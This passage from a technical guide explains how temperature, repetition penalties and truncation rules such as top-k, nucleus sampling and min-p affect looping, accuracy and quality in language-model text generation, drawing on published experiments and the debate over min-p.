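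In the star graph, this wandering made walks much longer. With exploration in the training data, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and its accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with nearly 100. In the test of recurring errors, where the model's probabilities were only slightly wrong, its walks were no longer than a perfect learner's (29.6 steps, compared with 29.9), and temperature almost completely fixed the problem. On AIME, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer replies than QwQ-32B at high temperatures. This is consistent with larger errors, although a small model may also need more steps for other reasons.

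People who train models could fix the errors, so they can fairly call a higher temperature a "stopgap." Someone who only chooses settings needs to know whether it improves the answers, and the evidence suggests that this depends on how much the model was looping before.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured looping, accuracy and reply length for a version of Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to 2 bits. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the looping rate from 28.8 to 18.0 per cent and average length from 10,248 to 7,325 tokens, while accuracy rose from 60.6 to 65.0 per cent. A 2-bit version of the smaller Qwen3-8B performed poorly at both temperatures, with accuracy of 16 to 17 per cent and nearly every reply looping or hitting the token limit.

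Raising the temperature helps less when a model rarely loops. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, on 60 mathematics problems. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 made its chains of thought a fifth longer and lowered accuracy from 66.7 to 60.0 per cent, a difference of four problems. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. As the temperature rose, gpt-oss-20b did better when reasoning at medium effort, two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, and the other models got worse when answering without reasoning. A model may therefore need a different temperature when its reasoning is switched off.

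### Training against loops

If learning errors cause loops, better training should reduce them. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the announcement of a small 2026 reasoning model for phones and laptops, reports the loop rate after each stage of training. The rate was 15.7 per cent after the first stage, 15.0 per cent after the model had learned to imitate example replies, 4.3 per cent after preference training and 0.4 per cent after reinforcement learning.

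For the preference stage, the company generated five replies to each prompt with random sampling and one with greedy decoding. It used the best reply as the example to follow. If one of the six looped, the company used it as the example to avoid, regardless of its quality otherwise. Early in reinforcement learning, the company also penalised repeated sequences of tokens.

*LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, a guide from the makers of the popular serving program vLLM, recommends running the model at a temperature of just 0.05 with a mild repetition penalty. A low temperature is therefore not always dangerous for a reasoning model, although the penalty may have helped here along with the training.

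In July, Liquid AI's *News and Updates* (2026) announced a separate repair stage called Final Token Preference Optimization. Liquid AI reports that it reduced the loop rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent and improved scores on other tests. Training for too long tended to damage the model and often created new loops. All these figures are the developer's own and concern small models, so they don't show how often the largest models of 2026 loop.

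### Choosing a temperature

Users who can set a reasoning model's temperature should start with the developer's recommended value and test others around it. For a first sweep, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are enough, plus the recommended value if it isn't among them. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used steps of 0.1 up to 1.2 and 1,024 replies per question at every temperature above 0, which few users could afford. Even a sweep of six temperatures with 1,200 replies each, at 10,000 tokens a reply, would use 72 million tokens. Top-k, top-p and any penalty must stay the same throughout, or the sweep will have the same weakness as the LoopBench comparison.

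As in a trial of greedy decoding, the problems should come from the intended use, include many hard ones, and have answers that the tester can check. When the budget is tight, adding more problems is better than generating more replies to each.

The token limit must be high because chains of thought are long. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Qwen3-0.6B produced no exact loops on 18 problems, but its replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, about a thirtieth of the limit for the models on AIME. vLLM advises against setting any limit for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking because it may cut off the chain of thought. For a temperature sweep, a sensible compromise is to use the same limit at every temperature, set well above the longest correct reply seen in a short trial.

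Three results then belong side by side for each temperature:

- **Loop rate.** The rule of 30 tokens repeated 20 times is a good default. The share of replies that hit the limit should stand next to it, because those replies may be unfinished without being loops.
- **Accuracy.** A reply that never reaches an answer counts as wrong.
- **Length.** The average includes loops that ran to the limit. If 10 per cent of replies loop for 30,000 tokens and the rest take 6,000, the average is 8,400. The median length of the correct replies shows whether the model also wanders when it doesn't loop.

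A rule that matches exact text misses chains that repeat the same reasoning in different words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 and found that a substantial share kept returning to steps the model had already identified as wrong, under both nucleus sampling and greedy decoding. The simplest way to find such chains is to read some of the longest wrong replies.

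Small differences in accuracy should not determine the choice of temperature. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate temperatures did best, with 50 correct answers out of 156 at both 0.4 and 0.7, compared with 49 at temperature 0 and 46 at 1.0. With 156 answers, chance typically moves a score by about six answers either way, so these results show no clear difference between the temperatures.

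A simple way to choose is to rule out temperatures that cause too many loops, then those with clearly lower accuracy, and pick the one with the shortest replies from the rest, because it costs least. If several are about equal, the developer's recommended value is the safest. A test on new problems should confirm the result, because the best of six scores is partly due to luck.

Sometimes no temperature passes. If the loops are numerical, a program can do the arithmetic instead. If a heavily compressed model produces them, a version with more bits per weight is worth trying before further tuning. If a small model stops looping but still writes far longer replies than a larger one on the same problems, the larger model may be cheaper per correct answer.

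## Using a repetition penalty, and what it damages

Raising the temperature makes loops rarer by adding randomness to every choice. A repetition penalty is more direct, because it lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, and it also works with greedy decoding. However, it also penalizes repetition that the text needs, such as a recurring name, bracket or digit.

### The multiplicative penalty

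Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known repetition penalty in *CTRL*, along with a 1.63-billion-parameter model. They wanted factual answers without loops, but random sampling sometimes gives Melbourne or Sydney as the capital of Australia, even when the model assigns Canberra the highest probability. As a compromise, they decoded greedily and divided the logit of every token the model had already generated by a number $\theta$, for which they recommended about 1.2. They warned that this works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

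Division lowers a logit only if it is positive. A logit of −3 divided by 1.2 becomes −2.5, which makes the token more likely. Current programs therefore multiply negative logits instead. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, give the rule for a token that has already appeared:

$$z'_i = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ z_i \cdot \theta & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

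Other tokens keep their logits. A $\theta$ of 1 has no effect, and a value below 1 makes repetition more likely. The penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or a hundred times.

Programs differ in which earlier tokens they count toward the penalty. The original method counted only generated tokens, but vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library also count the prompt. A change described in *Allow Exclusion of Input IDs from RepetitionPenaltyLogitsProcessor* lets Transformers users leave the prompt out. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens. This limits the damage to long texts, but a loop of 100 tokens can largely escape the penalty.

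### One setting, different effects

In the five-token example, A has a logit of 4 and B has a logit of 3. Suppose the text already contains A but none of the other tokens. A penalty of 1.2 lowers A's logit to 3.33, which is still the highest. With a penalty above 1.33, A's logit drops below B's, and greedy decoding picks B.

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the same penalty of 1.2 now lowers A from 14 to 11.67, below B's 13. The table shows the effect of this penalty after adding different constants to the logits. A's probability before the penalty is 0.64 in every row.

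| Added to every logit | A's logit | A after the penalty | B's logit | A's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | −7.2 | −7 | 0.35 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 | 0.47 |
| +10 | 14 | 11.67 | 13 | 0.15 |

The penalty's effect depends on how far a logit is from zero, while the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A value that works well on one model may therefore be far too strong or nearly useless on another, even if the two models give the same probabilities. Staruch and Graliński found that fine-tuned models were more sensitive to the penalty than the originals, and they suspect that fine-tuning had changed the size or spread of the logits.

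The effect of a repetition penalty can also depend on the decoding method. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, Transformers applies changes such as this penalty to logits when sampling but to log probabilities in beam search. Log probabilities are never positive, and they are close to zero for tokens with a probability near 1. In beam search, a penalty of 1.2 therefore leaves a token with a probability of 0.99 at about 0.99, so it has almost no effect on an established loop.

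The penalty also becomes less useful in a long text, where most ordinary words have already appeared. If every plausible next token has appeared and has a positive logit, the penalty divides all their logits by the same number. For those tokens, a penalty of 1.2 has the same effect as a temperature of 1.2, and greedy decoding picks the same token as before.

### Presence and frequency penalties

OpenAI's programming interface made two other penalties common, and both subtract from the logit instead of dividing it. Eye AI's *Parameter details* gives the formula, in which $c_i$ is the number of times the model has already generated token $i$:

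$$z'_i = z_i - \alpha_{\text{presence}} \cdot [c_i > 0] - \alpha_{\text{frequency}} \cdot c_i$$

The bracket is 1 if the token has appeared and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty is subtracted once, while the frequency penalty grows with every use. vLLM follows OpenAI's definition, counts tokens in the whole output but not in the prompt, and accepts penalty values from −2 to 2.

Because these penalties subtract from the logits, adding a constant to every logit doesn't change their effect. A presence penalty of 0.5 lowers A's probability from 0.64 to 0.51, whether its logit was 4 or 14. The effect does depend on whether the penalty is subtracted before or after dividing by the temperature. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, uses a formula that divides first. In a program that subtracts first, a temperature of 0.5 would double the penalty.

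Presence and frequency penalties have different effects on a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose the loop has raised its next token to a probability of 0.99 and the nearest rival has 0.005, so their logits differ by about 5.3. Even the largest presence penalty that vLLM allows can't close that gap, whereas a frequency penalty of 0.3 closes it after the token has been used 18 times. But the frequency penalty applies equally to punctuation. Once a reply contains 100 commas, the comma's logit has fallen by 30, which makes another comma practically impossible.

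### The ban on repeated sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. MindNLP, another software library, describes a ban on repeating any n-gram of a chosen length, and refers to an implementation in Fairseq, an older toolkit. The program rules out any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. If $n$ is 3 and each word is one token, "car" can't follow "the red" a second time.

Such a ban prevents every exact loop, but it also prevents the model from repeating a three-token name or a line of code, however probable the repetition is. A Hugging Face variant applies the ban only to sequences from the prompt and is meant to make chatbots more talkative. In its example, Alice says that she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves. Bob repeats her sentence when the ban is off and says that his cats are very cute when it is on. vLLM has no built-in ban, according to a reply in *Speeding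 up vllm inference for Qwen2.5-VL*, a thread on its forum, so users have to add their own code.

| Method | Effect on a token that has appeared | Counts the prompt? | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative penalty | Divides a positive logit, multiplies a negative one | Not in CTRL; yes in vLLM and, by default, Transformers | Whole text; 64 tokens by default in llama.cpp |
| Presence penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount | Not in vLLM | Whole output |
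| Frequency penalty | Subtracts an amount for each use | Not in vLLM | Whole output |
| N-gram ban | Removes it if it would complete a repeated sequence | Usually | Whole text |

### Damage to necessary repetition

Some text has to repeat itself exactly to be correct. A program has to use the same variable name each time, and one changed letter can stop it from running. A list of addresses in one city has to repeat the city's name. If a user asks for one third to 30 decimal places, every digit is a 3. Suppose the model writes one digit per token and, before the penalty, the logit for 3 is always 5.3 higher than the next-highest logit. With a frequency penalty of 0.3, the first eighteen 3s lower the logit for 3 by 5.4, so the nineteenth digit will be wrong.

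The damage is less obvious in ordinary prose. As the penalty lowers the scores of common words, the model uses synonyms, then rarer words and odd punctuation. A report may refer to the same person by three different descriptions because each use of her name made the next one less likely.

Staruch and Graliński measured a related effect in grammar correction, where the model should copy most of the input. They tested Qwen3-4B, Gemma2-9B and EuroLLM-22B on English, German and Ukrainian with greedy decoding. The multiplicative penalty also applies to words in the prompt, so it makes every word of the original sentence less likely. As the penalty rose above 1.0, precision (the share of the model's changes that were correct) fell, while recall (the share of errors it corrected) rose because the model changed more of the text.

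Even a penalty of 1.05 had a clear effect on a fine-tuned version of Gemma2-9B. Precision fell for all ten of the error types whose recall rose most, including by 12 percentage points for adverbs and 11 for verbs. With stronger penalties, one model replaced "in spite of" with "despite" and another changed "criminal life" to "criminal lifestyle". Both original phrases were acceptable English, so a penalty can change wording without correcting anything.

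A repetition penalty below 1.0 did best on a combined score that gives precision more weight, in all 27 combinations of model, training and language in the main comparison. The largest gain in precision was 11.75 points, for EuroLLM-22B on Ukrainian without fine-tuning, at a penalty of 0.90. Some users may still accept lower precision in exchange for finding more errors.

Rewarding repetition also has risks. Transformers includes a setting that favours tokens from the prompt, intended to keep summaries close to their source. In Hugging Face's example, a small model given the prompt "Alice and Bob. The third member's name was" writes that the name was not mentioned. With the setting at 1.2, it writes "Bob" and then repeats the sentence.

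### Penalties on reasoning models

Long chains of thought make these problems worse, because almost every useful token recurs. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested the standard penalties on QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1, the multiplicative penalty from 1 to 1.5 and the frequency penalty from 0 to 1. They counted a reply as a loop if it repeated some piece of text at least 20 times and GPT-4o classified it as a malfunction.

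Even the best multiplicative penalty left up to about 4 per cent of replies looping at low temperatures. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values. The table gives the highest loop rate for each penalty across all strengths and temperatures tested.

| Model and task | Multiplicative penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 86.9% | 59.6% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 90.0% | 86.7% |
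| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 45.5% | 26.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 80.0% | 60.0% |

Setting a penalty too high can cause the repetition it is meant to prevent. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 at temperature 0, QwQ-32B repeated one token until its score fell too far, then repeated another. Ginart and colleagues suspect that the long replies had exhausted the common tokens the model needed. They also warn that a high multiplicative penalty can keep the model from using spaces and full stops.

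A repetition penalty doesn't help much when the model fails to stop. The README for SmallThinker-3B-Preview, a small reasoning model, recommends a higher repetition penalty for hard questions. In *Only exits reasoning some of the time*, quantflex reported that about eight in ten replies continued reasoning endlessly or took extremely long, and that raising the penalty a lot didn't help. This is one user's experience, but a penalty could plausibly make the problem worse. A chat prompt usually contains the marker that ended each earlier message, and the model needs to produce that marker to end its reply. If the penalty counts the prompt, it makes the marker less likely.

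### The LZ penalty

Ginart and colleagues propose penalising repeated sequences instead of single tokens. Their LZ penalty is based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a family of methods that shrink files by replacing repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy. The more a token would help compress the recent text, the more the penalty lowers its score.

At each step, the program takes the latest 32 tokens and looks for the longest match in the 512 tokens before them. Let $l$ be the length of the match and $d$ its distance back. For each candidate token $a$, the program calculates roughly how many bits the compressor would need to add it, leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate:

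$$\Delta(a) = \begin{cases} \log_2 |V| & \text{if } a \text{ is not in the window} \\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if } a \text{ is in the window but does not extend the match} \\ \log_2\left(1 + \frac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if } a \text{ extends the match} \end{cases}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\delta$ is the distance back to the token's match in the window. The program multiplies the result by 0.15 and adds the product to the logit.

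With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token that is absent from the window gains about 2.55. A token whose match is 256 tokens back gains 1.2 if it doesn't extend a repeated sequence. A token that would extend a ten-token repetition from 20 tokens back loses 0.14. The token that would continue the loop therefore loses about 2.7 relative to the absent token and 1.3 relative to the one matched 256 tokens back.

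A recently used comma is still at a disadvantage, since it gains only 0.3 if its match is four tokens back. The disadvantage shrinks as the comma gets further away and disappears once the comma leaves the window. With a frequency penalty, the disadvantage would grow with every use.

In the tests, the LZ penalty nearly eliminated loops, even with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B's accuracy on GPQA at temperature 0 was about 63 per cent with the LZ penalty and 57 per cent with no penalty. Calculating the penalty slowed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.55 per cent and a 32-billion-parameter model by 0.03 per cent.

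Two tokens' adjustments can differ by at most about 2.7, which is too little to overcome the 5.3-point lead in the example of an established loop. The method probably works by changing the model's output in the first few repetitions, before self-reinforcement becomes strong. It may be less effective when the prompt already contains a loop, and the published tests don't cover this case.

The evidence is also narrow. Both models come from the Qwen family, and both tasks reward a short final answer, so the tests wouldn't show whether the penalty damages code or long lists. Ginart and colleagues expect the penalty could do worse when a user asks for deliberate repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times. They found that a strength of 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high, which leaves little room for error on a new model. The method also needs support in the serving software.

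### When to use a penalty

The safest starting point is no penalty (1.0 for the multiplicative one and 0 for the other two), especially for code, calculations, structured data, quotations and any task that copies from the prompt. An n-gram ban is unsuitable for all of these. If the model's developer recommends a penalty, that value is worth testing.

If a model loops with penalties off, other causes are worth checking before adding one. Raschka's advice on debugging such loops starts with the chat template and tokenizer, then the marker that ends a reply, and only later compares sampling settings. A reasoning model may also need a higher temperature. When loops are rare, stopping them as they occur may be better than using a penalty to prevent them. vLLM has an optional detector that ends a reply once a sequence of tokens has repeated a chosen number of times. The user still has to discard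 or retry that reply, but the detector doesn't change any token scores, so other replies are unchanged.

A penalty makes most sense for fairly short, open-ended text from a small model that still loops at its recommended temperature. If the aim is to stop the model from repeating itself without discouraging words from the prompt, the effect of a small presence penalty is easier to predict than that of a multiplicative one.

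A test should compare several small values with no penalty, keeping every other setting the same. For the multiplicative penalty, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.1 are reasonable choices. It needs two sets of prompts. One should contain requests that have caused loops. The other should require exact repetition, for example:

- copying a list of 50 names, several of which share a surname
- writing a program that uses the same variables throughout and passes automatic tests
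- filling a table in which many cells have the same value
- writing out a number with a long run of identical digits.

For the second set, the tester counts every wrong name, digit and bracket, because a few such errors might barely change an overall quality score. The replies must be as long as the longest in real use, and some prompts should include a long conversation. The tester can compare the end of each long reply with its beginning to check for a drift towards rare words or missing punctuation.

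The earlier rule for counting loops (30 tokens repeated 20 times) can miss the fault that Ginart and colleagues saw, in which the model repeats one token for a while and then moves to another. A separate check for long runs of a single token will catch it. The best penalty value is the lowest one that clearly reduces loops without adding errors on the second set. If no value does both, the penalty should stay off.

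## Raising the temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens

People raise the temperature to stop loops or get livelier text, but this usually makes the text incoherent. For GPT-2 Large, pure sampling at temperature 1 was already too random. When Holtzman and colleagues used this setting to continue the news item about unicorns, the animals became cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros, who live in a desert and say "Lunch, marge." Truncation can prevent this, but some truncation rules fail when the temperature is high.

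### How a small tail spoils a long text

Suppose that bad tokens, ones that make no sense at that point, hold 1 per cent of the probability at every step. The chance that a 200-token text contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

This would fall to 5 per cent only if bad tokens held no more than about 1 part in 4,000 of the probability at each step. A capable model often recovers from one odd token, but the risk of ruined text grows with length.

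Temperature changes how much probability the tail holds. Take a step with one good token and 50,000 bad ones, whose logits are all 15 lower. The bad tokens' combined share is

$$\frac{50{,}000\, e^{-15/T}}{1 + 50{,}000\, e^{-15/T}}$$

At temperature 1, each bad token has a probability of about 1 in 3 million, and their combined probability is 1.5 per cent. This rises to 16 per cent at temperature 1.2, 69 per cent at 1.5 and 96.5 per cent at 2, with most of the increase between 1.2 and 1.5. At 0.7, the combined probability is about 1 in 40,000.

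The bad tokens outweigh the good one once the temperature exceeds the logit gap divided by the logarithm of the number of bad tokens, here 15/10.8, or 1.39. With a gap of 20, the limit would be 1.85. A model that separates good tokens from bad ones more sharply can therefore be sampled at a higher temperature. This may be one reason why models differ in their sensitivity to temperature, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found.

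### What each rule removes

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps a fixed amount of probability. Min-p sets its threshold relative to the likeliest token. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it as keeping token $i$ if

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_j p_j$$

and then rescaling the probabilities of the tokens that remain. They recommend a $p_{\text{base}}$ between 0.05 and 0.1. In terms of logits, a token survives if it is within $T \ln(1/p_{\text{base}})$ of the highest. With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$, that distance is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2, however many tokens the tail contains.

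The table shows each rule applied at temperature 2, after the program divides the logits by the temperature. It also includes a second kind of step, such as the first noun of a story, with 500 equally good tokens and the same 50,000 bad ones.

| Rule | One good token: share of bad tokens | 500 good tokens: share of bad tokens | 500 good tokens: good ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 96.5% | 5.2% | 500 |
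| Top-k = 40 | 2.1% | 0 | 40 |
| Top-k = 500 | 21.6% | 0 | 500 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 96.3% | 0.3% | 500 |
| Min-p = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

No single $k$ works for both steps. A $k$ of 40 discards 460 good tokens at the second step, and a $k$ of 500 keeps 499 bad ones at the first. Holtzman and colleagues estimate that the nucleus tends to range from one token to about a thousand, depending on the context.

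Nucleus sampling adapts to the context, but it fails to exclude bad tokens when the temperature is high. At the first step, the good token has only 3.5 per cent of the probability, so the program adds about 47,400 bad tokens to reach 95 per cent. The program starts including bad tokens at a temperature of about 1.09, when their combined share first exceeds 5 per cent.

Min-p does best here, partly because the 500 good tokens are all equally likely. Nguyen and colleagues give a case less favourable to min-p, in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 per cent. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first, while nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps three. If the second and third tokens were sensible, min-p would have removed useful variety.

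They also show the benefit of min-p on a real distribution. The model is predicting the next word in a sentence about rainbows, where the word names what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent at temperature 1 and 34.4 per cent at temperature 3. At temperature 3, nucleus sampling raises the probability of "light" only to 38.2 per cent, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and raises "light" to 80.9 per cent.

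Min-p has a limit too, since with $p_{\text{base}} = 0.05$ all 50,000 bad tokens would return together just above temperature 5. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes a rule based on a sharp drop among the highest logits, compares several methods at temperature 5 on the prompt "The capital of France is". Its rule kept only "Paris", while the others also kept unsuitable tokens. One prompt at such a high temperature is a good illustration but weak evidence about ordinary use.

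### Temperature before or after truncation

The results in the table depend on the program applying temperature before it truncates. If it truncates first, the good token has 98.5 per cent of the probability at temperature 1, so nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes every bad token. A temperature of 2 then changes nothing, because only one token is left. With the same settings, a program can therefore write a bad token 96 per cent of the time or never, depending on which step comes first.

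Top-k gives the same result in either order, since temperature doesn't change the ranking, but order can change which tokens min-p keeps. In the five-token example with $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$, min-p keeps all five tokens if the program applies a temperature of 2 first, but only A, B and C if it truncates first. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within a chosen number of standard deviations of the highest. Dividing the logits by the temperature scales the gaps and the standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens in either order.

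Truncating before applying temperature is safer at high temperatures, but it limits the variety that a higher temperature can add. If the documentation doesn't state the order, a user can test it by asking a question with one obvious answer at a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.95, with all other truncation off. Gibberish suggests that the program applies temperature first. A normal answer is weaker evidence that it truncates first, because some models answer normally at that temperature in either order.

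### What truncation did for GPT-2

The GPT-2 study shows the effect of truncation at temperature 1. Holtzman and colleagues compared decoding methods using a score called HUSE. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages was. A classifier then tried to tell human from generated text using only those ratings and the model's probabilities. A higher score means the classifier made more errors.

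| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling came closest to human text on perplexity and had the highest HUSE score. But its lead over top-k with $k = 640$ is small, and 200 passages per method may not be enough to confirm it. Nucleus sampling also produced mistakes, such as GPT-2 confusing whales with birds in the printed example about stranded whales.

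The HUSE scores for top-k and nucleus sampling come from slightly modified versions of the two methods. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which the classifier could exploit, and both methods at first scored close to 0. The researchers therefore generated the rated passages from a blend of 90 per cent truncated and 10 per cent untruncated probabilities. With $p = 0.95$, this left up to 0.5 per cent of the probability outside the nucleus, or about one token in a 200-token passage. The ratings thus support truncating most of the tail, but they don't cover passages generated with all of it removed.

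### The case for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as better than nucleus sampling in both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One of their main tests was GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the percentage of these problems that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. With greedy decoding, the model scored 84.91%.

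| Temperature | No truncation | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 81.50 | 83.24 | 83.32 |
| 1.0 | 75.21 | 80.36 | 80.44 |
| 1.5 | 10.39 | 48.37 | 67.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 32.15 |

The two truncation rules did equally well up to temperature 1. Above that, min-p lost accuracy much more slowly, as the arithmetic suggests it should, but it did not reach the greedy score at any temperature in the table. (For min-p at 0.1, the paper prints the same scores at temperatures 1.5, 2 and 3 for two different Llama models, so one row is probably a copying error.)

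Much of min-p's advantage may come from how strictly it cuts unlikely tokens rather than from the rule itself. At temperature 2, Mistral 7B solved 6.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems with min-p at its recommended strength. In another of the researchers' tables, it solved 30.4 per cent with top-k = 10 and a top-p of 0.5 combined. With min-p at 0.7, it solved 40.7 per cent, about the same as with greedy decoding. At that strength, min-p leaves few tokens to choose from, so the high temperature adds little variety.

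In a creative writing test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, stories written with min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 1.5 beat stories from plain sampling at temperature 1 in 56.5 per cent of comparisons, give or take 3.7 points. A run listed with the same settings and a different random seed won only 52.9 per cent, a margin that could be due to chance.

### The critics' reanalysis

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined this evidence and concluded that it did not show min-p to be better than older methods. In the human study, 54 people rated stories from Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity. The original paper compared min-p only with nucleus sampling and left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data, without saying so. The original researchers later added them.

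The paper claimed that min-p scored higher in all settings, but its statistical test pooled the settings. Some of the pooled scores came from nucleus sampling with $p = 0.1$, which is close to greedy decoding and scored very low on diversity. The critics excluded those scores and ran 12 separate tests. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. This correction is strict, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal. Still, this evidence doesn't support the claim that min-p is consistently better.

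They also ran a GSM8K experiment on nine models, most in both base and chat versions, with temperatures from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and six strengths for each truncation rule. They gave each method the same number of attempts to find its best setting. Min-p performed about as well as the others. With a different prompt format that the original researchers had requested, it did better on 2 of 12 models.

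Unlike the original benchmark, this experiment compares each method's best score. Many models scored best at low temperatures, where truncation matters little, so the results can't show which method is best at a fixed temperature of 1.5.

### The reply and a second human study

Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in response. They defended comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users usually pick a temperature first. They also withdrew the claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because the search behind it had produced many false matches. Their new figure is based on the popularity of programs that offer min-p. As Schaeffer and colleagues object, this doesn't measure how many people use min-p.

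The revision includes a second human study that used complete stories, more common nucleus settings and instructions to penalise incoherence. The table shows average quality out of 10. Plain sampling has two scores because people rated it alongside each pair of settings.

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Nucleus 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Nucleus 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43, 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
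| 2 | 1.03, 1.30 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03, 1.00 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p had the highest average quality and diversity in every comparison, but most of the differences at temperature 1 were small compared with their margins of error. Its large leads came at temperatures 2 and 3. The critics point out that min-p's quality was lower at those temperatures than at temperature 1, so someone who wants the best stories has no reason to raise the temperature that high.

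A possible reason to raise the temperature is greater diversity. The revised paper gives min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2 a diversity score of 7.80, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues instead calculate 5.80 from the published data, which would be lower than min-p's score at temperature 1. If they are right, the higher temperature reduced both quality and diversity at that setting.

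Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weaker results of their first study to the Hugging Face software they used, which they report applied temperature after truncation. They switched to vLLM, which applies it before. The order can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect plain sampling, which involves no truncation. Plain sampling's quality score at temperature 3 still fell from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. An excerpt from the first study contains the phrase "water cascader down massive cavern", which is odd but far more readable than untruncated text at temperature 3 should be. A default top-k setting left on could explain this, and the stricter instructions may also have lowered the scores.

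Both sides accept that min-p can help at high temperatures and that output quality is lower there, but they disagree about whether this makes min-p a better method. The critics have the stronger case for ordinary use, and a later paper, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, supports them. It compared plain sampling with six truncation settings on ten models, using GSM8K and a broad knowledge test. On models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no truncation rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. Min-p remains a reasonable choice for someone who needs a temperature well above 1.

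### Fewer loops but more factual errors

Text can become less accurate at a higher temperature while staying fluent. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 95 questions whose answers are short lists of well-known facts. A typical prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings for the model to complete. The researchers marked each answer as correct, repeated or invented, and averaged the results over five replies per question at each temperature.

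As the temperature rose, Pythia-12B repeated itself less and gave more fabricated answers and fewer correct ones. The same trend appeared in other models and with nucleus sampling. The researchers suggest that random sampling sometimes skips a fact the model has learned. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at temperature 1 misses it 49 per cent of the time.

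The experiment's design makes part of this trade-off almost inevitable. The Olympic rings have only five colours besides the white background, so a model that fills all 25 places has to fill 20 of them with repeated or invented colours. A setting that reduces repetition will produce more inventions unless the model stops early or changes the subject. The loss of correct answers is more informative, because the prompt doesn't force it. The models were fairly old, and the researchers didn't test top-k or repetition penalties.

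The tests on compressed Qwen models showed that a higher temperature can improve accuracy in reasoning models that loop often. A model writing a chain of thought has a chance to detect a wrong step, but a model listing names usually doesn't, so the effect of temperature on factual accuracy needs a separate test.

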